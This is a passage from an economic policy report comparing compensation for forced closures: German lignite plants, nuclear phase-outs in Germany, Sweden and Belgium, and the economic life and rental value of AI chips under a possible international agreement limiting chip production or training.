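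Like the Dutch officials who priced the emissions cap, they used forward prices, taking those for electricity and carbon permits from the futures market. They used prices from the two weeks before closure for units that had already closed, and from late October and early November 2022 for the others. They lowered the electricity prices by 1.7% for 2023 and 3.2% for 2026 because the extra lignite plants would have added to supply. Then they discounted the results at 7.5% a year.

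| Figure for RWE | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| RWE's own estimate of its damage | €8.7 billion | €5.5 billion in lost profits and €3.2 billion in extra costs |
| Agreed payment | €2.6 billion, with a present value of €1.7 billion | The whole lignite exit |
| Lost profits in Germany's second calculation | €2.2 billion in present value | Eight units, up to the end of 2026 |
| Lost profits without 2026 | €2.0 billion in present value | The same eight units |

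The Commission had reason to trust these numbers because lignite operators usually sell their electricity and buy their permits up to three years ahead, so RWE could have locked in the profits that the consultants calculated. The Commission left out 2026 for the three units closing last, because RWE could not yet have sold that year's electricity in 2022, and the payment still passed its assessment.

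RWE could fairly argue that the calculation understated its loss, since it left out seven units that close later, income from selling heat, and the cost of replanning the mines. But the calculation also favoured RWE by using crisis prices. Germany had settled on the €2.6 billion by early 2021. The average German electricity price then rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Three of the units closed on 31 December 2021, so their valuation used prices from the same December weeks that made the Dutch emissions cap so expensive. The €2.6 billion stayed the same, but the loss used to justify it changed from decades of ordinary profits to a few years of crisis profits. Whether the newest plants would have made money in the 2030s remained untested.

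A three-year window is a poor measure for a plant that might run for decades. It would work much better for an asset with only three years of earnings left, provided its owner could have sold the output in advance at a known price.

In October 2022, RWE agreed to close its three newest units in March 2030 instead of at the end of 2038, for no extra money. In exchange, two older units, Neurath D and E, stayed on the market fifteen months longer, until March 2024. Germany wanted their electricity during the energy crisis, and argued that RWE's higher revenue from those months helped offset its losses after 2030. In capacity multiplied by time, RWE gave up about eighteen times as much as it gained.

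Discounting explains only part of this ratio. At 7.5% a year, a euro earned in 2034 was worth about 42 cents in 2022. RWE must also have expected little profit from lignite in the 2030s, or have seen other advantages in the deal. Either way, a year of operation was worth far more at one time than at another, and nobody could have known this from the length of the notice period.

### The lignite standby reserve

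Before the exit law, Germany tried a step between letting plants run and retiring them, forcing 2.7 gigawatts of lignite capacity off the market and into an emergency reserve (Raus 2016, *EU gives green light to German 2.7GW lignite power reserve*). The government wanted to rescue its 2020 emissions target. Lawyers had questioned the plan's legality because Germany chose the plants without a tender, but the European Commission approved it in May 2016.

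The reserve took in eight units. The first was to stop selling electricity in October 2016 and the last in October 2019, according to Enerdata's *European Commission clears closure German lignite-fired power plants*. Each unit stayed on standby for four years and then closed for good. The owners received about €1.6 billion for the profits they lost during those years.

That comes to roughly €590,000 per megawatt, or about €148,000 for each of the four years of standby. In the first auction, hard-coal owners could get at most €165,000 per megawatt for giving up coal permanently. The two figures don't measure the same loss, since lignite plants were cheaper to run and may have had more profit to lose, but standby was still expensive.

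In return, most of the pollution stopped at once and the government could still call on the plants in a shortage. Germany did need this insurance, and in 2022 it set up another temporary lignite reserve to save gas. But the environmental law group ClientEarth complained that the first reserve was cutting emissions by less than the government had promised. Its *Letter to European Commission on German lignite reserve* describes an expected shortfall of one million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If savings fell short, the government was supposed to agree further cuts with the operators by the end of 2018, but it missed that deadline.

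The 2020 law also uses standby, placing three units in it for one to four years before they close. One of RWE's units at Niederaußem is to enter at the end of 2029 and close at the end of 2033. This time a formula bases the payment on the unit's profits in the three years before it enters. Officials can check past profits more easily than forecast future ones, but an owner whose unit had three very good years will probably receive more than it lost.

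The European Commission treated the standby payment separately from the €2.6 billion closure payment. The standby payment covers the years a unit spends on standby, and the closure payment covers the time after it has shut. Without that separation, RWE could have collected compensation twice for the same lost years.

### Whom the long schedules served

RWE could keep earning money from some of its plants for years after the law passed, and an official study that the Commission used called a transition period a form of compensation in itself. But the benefit to RWE does not show that the government chose the dates for the company's sake.

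The law also commits Germany to reduce coal power gradually and in a socially acceptable way while keeping electricity secure and affordable. Coal still produced 31% of the country's electricity in 2022. The Bundestag also tied federal aid for the coal regions to the gradual reduction in coal power. Balkan Green Energy News puts Germany's planned spending on the exit at €40 billion, including payments to workers and investment in the regions. If that figure is right, the lignite owners' €4.35 billion was about a ninth of the total.

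The auction rules also imposed conditions that did not make closure more profitable for owners. The first auction excluded plants in a list of southern districts, presumably because the grid depended on them. Bidders had to show that a collective agreement covered the jobs they would cut. They also had to let grid operators have their generators converted and use them to stabilize the grid for up to eight years.

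The ages of the plants are stronger evidence. The same study, which the environment ministry commissioned, concluded that the government could close a fully written-off plant without compensating the owner, but recommended giving the owner one or two years to adapt as a precaution. Two of RWE's units at Weisweiler opened in 1974 and 1975, and will run until 2028 and 2029. RWE did not need eight or nine years of notice to recover an investment made almost half a century earlier. Mine planning, local jobs and the electricity supply explain those dates better, although RWE keeps whatever the plants earn until they close.

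Neurath F and G fit the compensation theory better, since they were among RWE's newest units and originally had until 2038 to close. But in 2022 the government shortened their schedule by almost nine years without adding cash, which would be odd if it had considered every one of those years compensation it owed.

An owner loses little from short notice if the asset has almost no remaining value. Niederaußem D, a unit that opened in 1968, closed at the end of 2020, less than five months after the law was adopted. The Dutch state had paid the owner of its Hemweg plant in a similar position, but Germany claimed no lost profits for Niederaußem D in its second calculation. The Commission had also doubted whether the unit could have met newer pollution standards beyond 2020.

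Environmental groups argued that Germany was paying companies to close many lignite plants that would soon have closed anyway. The European Environmental Bureau pointed out that coal plants worldwide had retired at an average age of 46. By its count, the law made only three of RWE's fifteen units and seven of LEAG's eleven close earlier than they otherwise would have. ClientEarth said that a schedule running to 2038 would even delay the end of lignite.

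A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the year. A lignite plant emits about one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour it generates. In 2020 that megawatt-hour sold for €30.5 on average, a permit for the tonne cost €25, and mining the fuel cost about €15.5, assuming the plant turned 40% of its heat into electricity. The plant therefore lost around €10 per megawatt-hour before paying its staff. In 2022 the same calculation gives a profit of about €139. Real results were less extreme, because companies sell much of their output years ahead and some mining costs continue when a plant stops. But the critics and the Commission could each be right about the market they were looking at.

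Hard-coal owners may also have received money for plants that had little left to earn. In an expert statement to the Bundestag on the draft law, Matthes wrote that the market for coal power had changed significantly since the negotiations that shaped the law. In an auction, the owner of a plant that loses money will accept almost any payment for closing it. A low bid costs the government less than the cap, but the government may still be paying for a closure that would have happened without payment.

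Germany's later agreement with LEAG addresses this risk more directly. The Commission approved it in November 2025, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* reproduces its statement. Part of the money covers the fixed extra costs of closing early, such as supporting workers and restoring the mines. Officials will calculate the rest, which compensates for lost profits, only when each plant closes. If lignite no longer makes money by then, LEAG should receive less than the full €1.75 billion.

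RWE had opposed this kind of adjustment to its own payment, arguing that it would remove the certainty both sides had negotiated for. A fixed sum does provide that certainty, but the government may end up paying for profits the owner would never have earned.

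## When a promised operating period is changed in a nuclear exit

A government that has paid cash for a closure can't easily take the money back, but a new parliament can change a closure date with an ordinary vote. Notice therefore compensates an owner only if later governments keep to it. *Reliable notice* is a notice period the owner can plan around, either because the government is unlikely to move the deadline or because it has agreed in advance what it will pay if it does. Germany and Belgium gave their nuclear operators long closure schedules and later changed them, while Sweden closed a reactor at short notice and compensated the owner.

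### Germany's 32 years

In June 2000 the German government and the country's main electricity companies agreed to phase out nuclear power. The agreement allowed each reactor to run for a standard 32 years from the start of commercial operation (Bundesregierung 2000). Neither side expected the deal to lead to compensation claims. Parliament put the terms into law in 2002, reasoning that owners would have time to recover their investment and make an adequate profit.

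The law limited how much more electricity each reactor could generate instead of setting fixed closing dates, and owners could transfer these allowances between reactors. The annex to the agreement, BMUV's *Reststrommengen (netto) für die einzelnen KKW*, allows the nineteen working reactors a total of 2,516 terawatt-hours from the start of 2000. That was enough for just under 15 years of operation on average at the yearly output the negotiators assumed.

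RWE dropped a lawsuit for damages over its Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which was not running, in exchange for the right to generate another 107 terawatt-hours at other plants.

The government also guaranteed that the reactors could operate undisturbed if they met the safety rules. It promised not to tighten the underlying safety standard or single out nuclear power through taxes. These promises guarded against new restrictions during the notice period, such as the cap the Netherlands later placed on coal emissions.

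### Two reversals in ten months

The coalition that took office after the 2009 election wanted to use nuclear power longer, as a bridge to other energy sources. On 28 October 2010 the Bundestag voted to give the reactors an average of 12 more years. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), this extension added almost twice as much electricity as the reactors were still allowed to produce under the 2002 law.

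On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Five days later the German environment ministry announced a moratorium. A new law that took effect on 6 August cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates for the first time.

The new dates largely preserved the 32 years. The clear exception was Krümmel, a reactor jointly owned by Vattenfall and E.ON. It lost its right to produce electricity that same day, after about 27 years. Krümmel had been out of operation, and its owners planned to restart it at the end of 2011. Under the 2002 law they did not need to hurry, because they could use the reactor's remaining electricity allowance later. When the fixed date arrived, more than half of its allowance from 2000 was still unused.

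In 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let the state cancel the 12-year extension granted in 2010 without paying for the lost electricity. But the state had to make up for investments made in reliance on the extension, and for electricity allotted in 2002 that Vattenfall and RWE could no longer produce. The 2002 allotment had replaced an earlier right to run the reactors without a time limit, so cutting it took away part of what the operators had received for losing that right. The 2010 extension came from a change in energy policy and did not make up for any earlier loss.

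The government thus owed money over a schedule that had originally required no payment, even though it had kept most of its promise. Vattenfall and RWE stood to lose 81 to 88 terawatt-hours between them, about 3% of what the 2002 law had allowed the whole industry to generate. E.ON and EnBW, the other two large operators, had more time than they needed. A different order of closing dates could have avoided the shortfall without delaying the end of nuclear power.

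The owners also had to wait for a remedy. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (November 2020) reports that the legislature had still not corrected the 2011 law more than two years after the deadline.

### Barsebäck 1 and payment in electricity

On 5 February 1998 the Swedish government ordered the Barsebäck 1 reactor to close by the end of June, less than five months later. Sydkraft, whose subsidiary owned the reactor, challenged the order in court. The Supreme Administrative Court suspended the closure in May, upheld the order a year later and gave the company until the end of November 1999, 17 months after the original deadline.

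Swedish law entitled the owner to compensation on roughly the same terms as expropriation, but capped a reactor's assumed operating life at 40 years. Barsebäck 1 had about fifteen and a half of those years left when it closed. In exchange, Sydkraft wanted the same generating capacity, at the same production cost and with the same environmental impact, according to the government's bill to parliament, *Godkännande av avtal om ersättning i samband med stängning av Barsebäcksverket, m.m* (Regeringen, 2000).

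The state didn't have a power plant to offer, so its negotiator turned to Vattenfall, a state-owned company with four reactors at Ringhals. Vattenfall and Sydkraft put Ringhals and Barsebäck into a joint business, and Sydkraft received 25.8% of it. This share was meant to give Sydkraft as much electricity over time as both Barsebäck reactors would have produced if the first had stayed open. Because Ringhals was cheaper to run, Sydkraft would pay Vattenfall 113 million kronor a year for the difference.

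The negotiators still had to forecast the price of electricity to work out what Vattenfall had given up. They assumed it would rise from 17 öre (0.17 kronor) per kilowatt-hour in 2000 to 26 öre by 2015. If they were wrong, the error mostly affected the deal between Vattenfall and the state, because Sydkraft received electricity. Sydkraft described the result as full compensation.

The state's costs under the agreement came to about 5.9 billion kronor:

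| What the state paid for | Cost in kronor |
|---|---|
| Part of Vattenfall's compensation for giving up a share of Ringhals | 2.6 billion |
| Extra costs of running Barsebäck 2 alone | 2.2 billion in present value |
| Extra costs of keeping Barsebäck 1 shut down until demolition | 1.1 billion in present value |

More than half of this money paid for the side effects of closing one reactor early. If both reactors had run for 40 years, they would have closed two years apart and could have shared most of these costs. World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Sweden Appendix 1* puts the cost to taxpayers at 5.7 billion kronor, plus the payment for running Barsebäck 2 alone. This seems too high, because the 5.7 billion in the bill is the total Vattenfall received, which already includes Sydkraft's yearly payments and most of the Barsebäck 2 payment.

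The agreement also settled how the state would pay if it later closed Barsebäck 2. The government had hoped to close it by July 2001, but the reactor ran until May 2005. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Vattenfall then received 4.1 billion kronor over four years, plus about 1.5 billion for extra costs up to 2017. The owners knew how the parties would work out the compensation before they knew when the reactor would close.

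Sweden tried for two years to agree on a closure schedule with its nuclear companies, but the talks ended without a deal in October 2004. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the companies insisted that later governments must not be able to change the schedule, while the government wanted a gentleman's agreement. They also disagreed about whether to assume a reactor life of 40 or 60 years. The companies evidently thought that extra years were worth much less if the next government could take them away.

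### Belgium's 40-year rule

Belgium gave its nuclear operators long notice instead of cash. Its law of 31 January 2003 banned new reactors and required the seven existing ones to close after 40 years of operation. Doel 1, for example, had to close on 15 February 2015, so its owner had twelve years' notice.

Only two of Belgium's seven reactors, Doel 3 and Tihange 2, closed permanently after 40 years. Successive governments allowed the other five to run about ten years longer. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*, amendments in 2013 and 2015 gave Doel 1 its extra decade. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government extended the operation of the two newest reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, from 2025 to 2035.

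In May 2025 Belgium's parliament voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to abandon the nuclear phase-out (AFP, *Belgium parliament votes to ditch nuclear power phase-out*, 2025). The vote removed the closing dates and the ban on new reactors.

Engie, the French company that owns Belgium's nuclear operator, had wanted to leave nuclear power and had planned for the closures. Mediafax's *FT*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, describes Engie as reluctant when it agreed in 2023 to keep the last two reactors open. Engie asked Belgium to compensate it for the cost of changing its plans. An extension may be expensive for an owner that has let staff go, stopped ordering fuel and started planning demolition.

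In April 2026 the Belgian government and Engie began negotiating a state takeover of all seven reactors, including those that had shut down. They stopped dismantling immediately, and the government agreed to cover some of Engie's decommissioning costs, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors*. The government was considering restarting Tihange 1, where workers were due to remove control equipment within weeks.

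*Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that by late October Prime Minister Bart De Wever had drafted laws to force a takeover if the talks failed. *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the government and Engie then moved their target date for agreeing on terms to 12 December 2026. The Belgian state, which had required Engie to close its reactors, may now force it to hand them over, partly so that some can run again.

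### How expected extensions affect investment

An owner who expects an extension has a reason to keep spending on an asset that is due to close. Suppose the solvent workshop's machine must stop in two years, and a new motor would cost $150,000 and earn an extra $50,000 a year. If the owner believes the deadline, he won't buy the motor, because it would return only $100,000. If he thinks there is an even chance of three more years, the expected return rises to $175,000 and he buys it.

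The new motor also makes the machine worth more, so the owner would lose more at the deadline and has a stronger reason to lobby for an extension. Owners who expect an extension may therefore make one more likely. An owner who had expected ten-year extensions in Belgium would have been right about five of the seven reactors. Engie's reluctance shows that owners do not always invest in the hope of an extension, particularly if they want to leave the business anyway.

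A government should be able to change its schedule, because people may learn more about a danger or become less willing to accept it, as many Germans did after Fukushima. A schedule that protected owners completely would leave everyone else exposed to the danger until the last day. The Barsebäck agreement is a better model, because the state kept the power to close the second reactor early and had already agreed how it would compensate the owner.

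### Whether shorter notice is more reliable

A thirty-year schedule spans about seven elections, while a two-year schedule may not include any. Germany's 2002 schedule lasted eight years before parliament changed it, and Belgium's lasted ten. With a 5% chance of a change each year, which is lower than either case suggests, a two-year schedule would have a 90% chance of remaining unchanged, compared with 21% for a thirty-year schedule.

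But a small change matters much more when the schedule is short. The table assumes that an asset earns the same amount every year, and it discounts later earnings at 5%. Its last two rows combine the size of the loss with the 5% yearly chance of a change.

| | Two years' notice | Thirty years' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the schedule survives unchanged | 90% | 21% |
| Share of the notice period's value in its last year | 49% | 1.5% |
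| Expected loss if a change removes only the last year | 5% | 1% |
| Expected loss if a change closes the asset at once | 7% | 41% |

Short notice is therefore more reliable if the main danger is that a new government will end the whole arrangement, but less reliable if governments tend to move deadlines by a year or so. If an asset earns most of its money early, as AI chips may, the last year of notice makes up less of the total value. For example, if an asset earns twice as much in the first year of a two-year notice period as in the second, losing the second year would remove about a third of the period's value, compared with half if income were equal in both years.

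The government that promised an operating period can also be the one that changes it. The German moratorium came less than five months after the vote to extend the reactors' lives, with the same coalition in power. A two-year schedule for AI chips could come under similar pressure if an accident or a new capability made officials unwilling to wait. The government might then have to choose between paying for much of the chips' remaining value and leaving them running.

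Postponing a closure could matter just as much as bringing it forward. If a chip has three years of earnings left and its owner gets two years' notice, one extra year lets him collect all of those earnings. The closure rule would then no longer shorten the chip's useful life.

A court challenge can cause such a delay without a new law. Sydkraft's 17 months in court equaled about a twelfth of the time Barsebäck 1 had left at its first deadline, assuming a 40-year operating life. If an AI chip had two years of earnings left, the same delay would cover more than two-thirds of that time.

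## How long an AI accelerator earns money

The share of an AI chip's income that a notice period or court delay covers depends on how long the chip would have kept earning. People who argue about this often mean different things by a chip's life. Its *physical life* ends when it breaks, its *accounting life* ends when its owner has written its cost down to zero, and its *economic life* ends when running it no longer pays. Only the economic life determines how much the owner loses if a rule stops the chip early.

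### Physical life

Data-centre chips seldom break. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the chips' memory another 72, which together come to about nine faults a year for every hundred chips. People often quote this as a 9% failure rate, but Meta was counting interruptions, as the investor Zeoli (2026) explains in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* Most memory errors go away once the chip stops using the damaged part of its memory and restarts.

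Replacements are much rarer. On Delta, an American research cluster, staff replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. These rates are based on only six replaced cards, and the H100s had run for just 146 days. Even if the true rate were 3% a year, five out of six chips would still work after six years.

The operators of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, use GPUs intensively for five or six years and then move them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, about nine years after it began renting them out. An unnamed Google architect said in 2024 that data-centre GPUs last one to three years, but the head of Google's infrastructure later said the company's own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use.

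A working chip can also lose software support. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from the newest version of CUDA, the software programmers use to run work on its chips. The V100 was then about eight years old.

### Accounting life

Accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years the company expects to use it. A $40,000 chip with a six-year life adds about $6,700 a year to reported costs, and a three-year life would double that. A table by theCUBE Research shows that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all extended their estimates from three or four years to six between 2017 and 2024. After that, their estimates diverged.

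| Company | Depreciation period | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 years in 2023 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 years in 2023 |
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some AI hardware | Shortened in 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Lengthened in January 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Loan terms assume no resale value at the end |

Amazon cited the faster pace of technology as its reason (Blockworks, *The useful lives of machines*). Meta's change cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). The terms for CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and borrows heavily to buy them, come from *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

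These choices would change what a government paid under a formula like Alberta's, which started from book value, even though they don't change what a chip earns. After three years, the $40,000 chip has a book value of $20,000 under a six-year life and $16,000 under a five-year life, so two owners of identical chips would receive different amounts if their accountants had assumed different lives.

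### The dispute over five or six years

*Lifespan of AI Chips*, a Princeton blog post by Kshirsagar from autumn 2025, discusses how long AI chips last. Large technology companies were then on course to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year. In November the investor Michael Burry started a public dispute over the question. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). Burry thought chips had an economic life of two or three years, about as long as companies took to replace them.

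The critics had good reasons. Nvidia now releases a new generation of chips roughly every year, and each does much more work for the same electricity. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a data centre short of power cannot justify using it on old chips, and that running H100s there would make no sense "at any rental price" once Blackwell, the next generation, became widely available. Owners could not count on selling the old chips either, because most potential buyers with suitable power and cooling already had chips of their own to get rid of.

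Nvidia said its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years based on how long they have actually used them, according to the National Law Review. CoreWeave said that when a contract for a batch of H100s expired, it immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. An old chip can also move to easier work. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* describes an A100 that a company buys in 2021 to train models, switches in 2024 to answering users who want quick replies, and by 2026 uses for large batches of non-urgent work.

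Some of the disagreement comes from how critics and others define obsolescence. Fortune (2026) describes a test used by Brightman, one of the critics, under which hardware is obsolete when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and the yearly share of its purchase price. This is a sensible way to judge whether the chip was a good investment, but an owner who has already paid for it will keep running it as long as it brings in more than it costs to run. A chip can therefore fail Brightman's test after three years and still have years of income ahead, which its owner would lose under a closure rule.

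In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) conversely warns that the accounting may be wrong, or the investment unprofitable, even if old chips still work. The way to find out what old chips are worth is to look at what people pay for them.

### What old chips rent and sell for

The H100 went on sale during a shortage and at first rented for more than $8 an hour. The figures below come from Zeoli and mix *spot* rents, which are for short, immediate use, with rents under one-year contracts, which are usually lower per hour.

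| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of rental |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Not specified |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and six years later it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour. In August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The design will be nine years old by then, but the chips may be younger because customers kept buying A100s after 2020.

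Zeoli also works out what an H100 bought in late 2023 would earn over six years. He assumes it cost $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and that customers use it 70% of the time. For the last three years he uses the $2.35 contract rate.

| Year | Income after running costs | Still to earn at the start of the year | Book value at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,500 | $101,000 | $40,000 |
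| 2 | $17,800 | $68,500 | $33,300 |
| 3 | $14,700 | $50,700 | $26,700 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| 5 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $13,300 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $6,700 |

The H100 in the table earns half its money in the first two years and almost two-thirds in the first three. It pays for itself early in its second year. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that, at October 2025 rents, a $3 million rack of 72 newer Blackwell chips would also pay for itself in about a year, with a wide margin of error. For most of its life, then, the H100 has already earned back its price but still has far more to earn than its book value. A government that compensated only unrecovered investment, as Los Angeles considered doing for its oil wells, would owe the owner nothing after the second year.

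Resale prices give a much lower value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on discarded GPUs, collected prices from eBay. By March 2026, a V100 cost $60, 99.4% less than at launch, and a 40 GB A100 cost $1,900, 84.2% less. Yet at Zeoli's rents and running costs, an A100 brings in $3,800 to $7,200 a year, so its owner would earn the resale price in three to six months.

A loose A100 bought on eBay needs a server, a network, power, cooling and a customer before it can earn money. Larger lots rarely reach the market, partly because, as Cape Fear Advisors found, the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Compensation based on resale prices would therefore be far too low for the owner of a working cluster, though it might suit a university with a few spare cards.

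### When a chip stops being worth running

Electricity is a smaller part of this decision than one might expect. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) calculates a chip's hourly power cost by multiplying the kilowatts it draws by the price of electricity and by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 for cooling and other overheads. Turning this round gives the electricity price at which the owner should switch the chip off:

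break-even price = (hourly rent − other running costs) ÷ (kilowatts × overhead factor)

An A100 server draws 6.5 kilowatts at full load, about 0.8 for each of its eight chips. At the lowest rent of $1.02, with Zeoli's $0.36 for data-centre space and an overhead factor of 1.4, the A100 breaks even at an electricity price of about $0.58 per kilowatt-hour. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates a cost of $0.14 to $0.21 for companies that build their own gas power plants in Colorado, an expensive way to get electricity. Even at $0.21, the A100 would be worth running until its rent fell to about $0.60.

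Princeton CITP's objection is stronger because it concerns what else the owner could do with the power. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, so the power for one Blackwell chip could run about 2.2 A100s, which together rent for $2.30 to $3.50 an hour. Tunguz (2026) gives a spot rent of $4.95 an hour for the Blackwell B200 in April, which is $1.40 to $2.70 more. Buying the B200 costs about $1.40 an hour if the price is spread over five years, so replacing the A100s gains the owner between nothing and about $1.30 an hour, before interest.

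An owner who replaces old chips with Blackwell racks may also need a new building. Tom's Hardware reports that many older halls supply about 20 kilowatts per rack and cool the chips with air, while Blackwell racks need liquid cooling and six times as much power. Until someone rebuilds such a hall, its owner can only keep the old chips or leave the racks empty. Owners have a much stronger reason to discard old chips when the new ones can use the same power and building.

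### What scarcity does to the three-to-five-year figure

In October 2025 the critics' estimate of a three-to-five-year economic life looked reasonable. The H100's rent had fallen from over $8 to $1.70 in a little over two years, or by about half each year. At that pace it would have dropped below running costs in late 2027, when the earliest chips would be between four and five years old. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because the $1.70 was for a one-year contract.

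Rents then rose, which *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes to demand for generated images and video and for AI agents, which carry out many steps of work on their own. At the same time, memory prices rose sharply and server makers raised their prices by even more, so some companies delayed new data centres. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. Some H100 customers renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, although most of the industry had expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down.

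Rents kept rising into autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, a later version of the H100, 120% for the B200, and 35% for the H100. Even the A100 cost more than at the start of the year. In November Nvidia's finance chief said that customers renewing contracts for chips of the H100's generation had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). She had an obvious interest in saying so, but the rental indices also show rates rising.

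When rent rises, the owner's income after running costs rises by a larger percentage, because running costs stay the same. When the one-year H100 rate rose 38%, from $1.70 to $2.35, income after running costs rose by half. An owner whose chips had three earning years left would have claimed about $24,000 per chip in compensation in October 2025 and $36,000 five months later. The Dutch government faced the same dependence on the valuation date when it valued coal plants using electricity prices from a single day in December.

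Scarcity therefore extends a chip's economic life well beyond five years. The A100 is more than six years old and still rents for at least two and a half times its running costs. If its rent falls at the usual 18% a year, an H100 renting for $2.35 would take about nine more years to reach $0.40, so lost software support or a better use for the building would probably end its use before then. Three to five years is still a good estimate of how long a chip takes to earn most of its money. In Zeoli's example, a chip earns 64% of its six-year total in the first three years and 88% in the first five.

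The shortage may not last. The price AI companies charge for their models' output fell nearly 60% between May and November 2026, and Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Some buyers also thought the 2023 shortage was permanent, and about a year later rents had fallen to roughly half of what they had agreed to pay.

### How an agreement would change depreciation

Wear explains little of this decline. The A100's rent fell 18% a year, but fewer than one chip in a hundred needs replacing each year. In 2026, rents rose even though every chip was a year older. Old chips lose value mainly because customers can get the same work done more cheaply on new ones. An agreement that slowed production of new chips would remove much of this cause, so old chips would keep their value for longer.

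A ban on large training runs would lower rents for existing chips. Companies that rent clusters to train new models would need fewer of them, and the chips they gave up would compete for inference work. The size of this effect, and of a halt in chip production, can be roughly calculated for an H100 bought in late 2023 that now rents for $2.35 an hour and has six more years to run, using Zeoli's running costs and hours of use and a 5% interest rate. The 18% figure comes from the A100's record. The other two figures are assumptions: rents fall 5% a year if nobody makes new chips, and a training ban cuts them by 30% at once.

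| Scenario | Rent in the first year | Yearly fall after that | Remaining value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | $2.35 | 18% | $36,000 |
| No new chips | $2.35 | 5% | $53,000 |
| No large training runs | $1.65 | 18% | $21,000 |
| Neither | $1.65 | 5% | $33,000 |

With these numbers the two effects nearly cancel. If the training ban lowered rents by less than about a quarter, the agreement as a whole would make old chips more valuable.

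Some evidence for the supply effect comes from China, where American export rules keep out Nvidia's best chips. Black-market prices for these chips more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026*, which cites press reports. Prices were rising elsewhere too, so the rules cannot explain all the increase.

The demand effect is harder to estimate. Inference would stay legal and would absorb some of the chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use only a small part of the world's computing power. But SemiAnalysis links the surge in demand partly to the success of new models. If nobody could train better ones, demand might level off once people had found uses for the existing ones. Demand could weaken more for older chips than for new ones, since H100s offer some of the best value for training,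 while the largest models run best on the newest racks, according to SemiAnalysis.

The two effects would also arrive at different times. A training ban would lower demand on the day it starts, but supply would keep growing for some months after production stopped, because chips that have left the factory still have to reach data centres. Epoch AI roughly estimated that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running. Rents would therefore fall at first and hold up later.

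A fall in rent would not always hurt the chips' owner, because AI companies often rent very large clusters on four- or five-year contracts. If such a contract survived a training ban, the AI company would keep paying for chips it could no longer use as planned, and it would have a better claim to compensation than the owner.

Because the agreement itself changes prices, a government also has to decide which price to use. If a halt to production lifts the value of an H100 from $36,000 to $53,000, the extra $17,000 comes from the government's own policy, much as the zoning in *Gage* protected the old business from competitors. Using rents from before the announcement would exclude both this gain and the loss from the training ban. But owners would be underpaid if rents were unusually low that month, and the public would overpay if they were unusually high.

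### The age and value of the chips in use

A chip earns most of its money within a few years, but the world's chips are so new that they have yet to earn most of theirs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 60% of the computing power ever sold is less than a year old and 84% is less than two. The average H100-equivalent was sold about 13 months ago. Retirements hardly affect these figures, because the older chips were few and much weaker.

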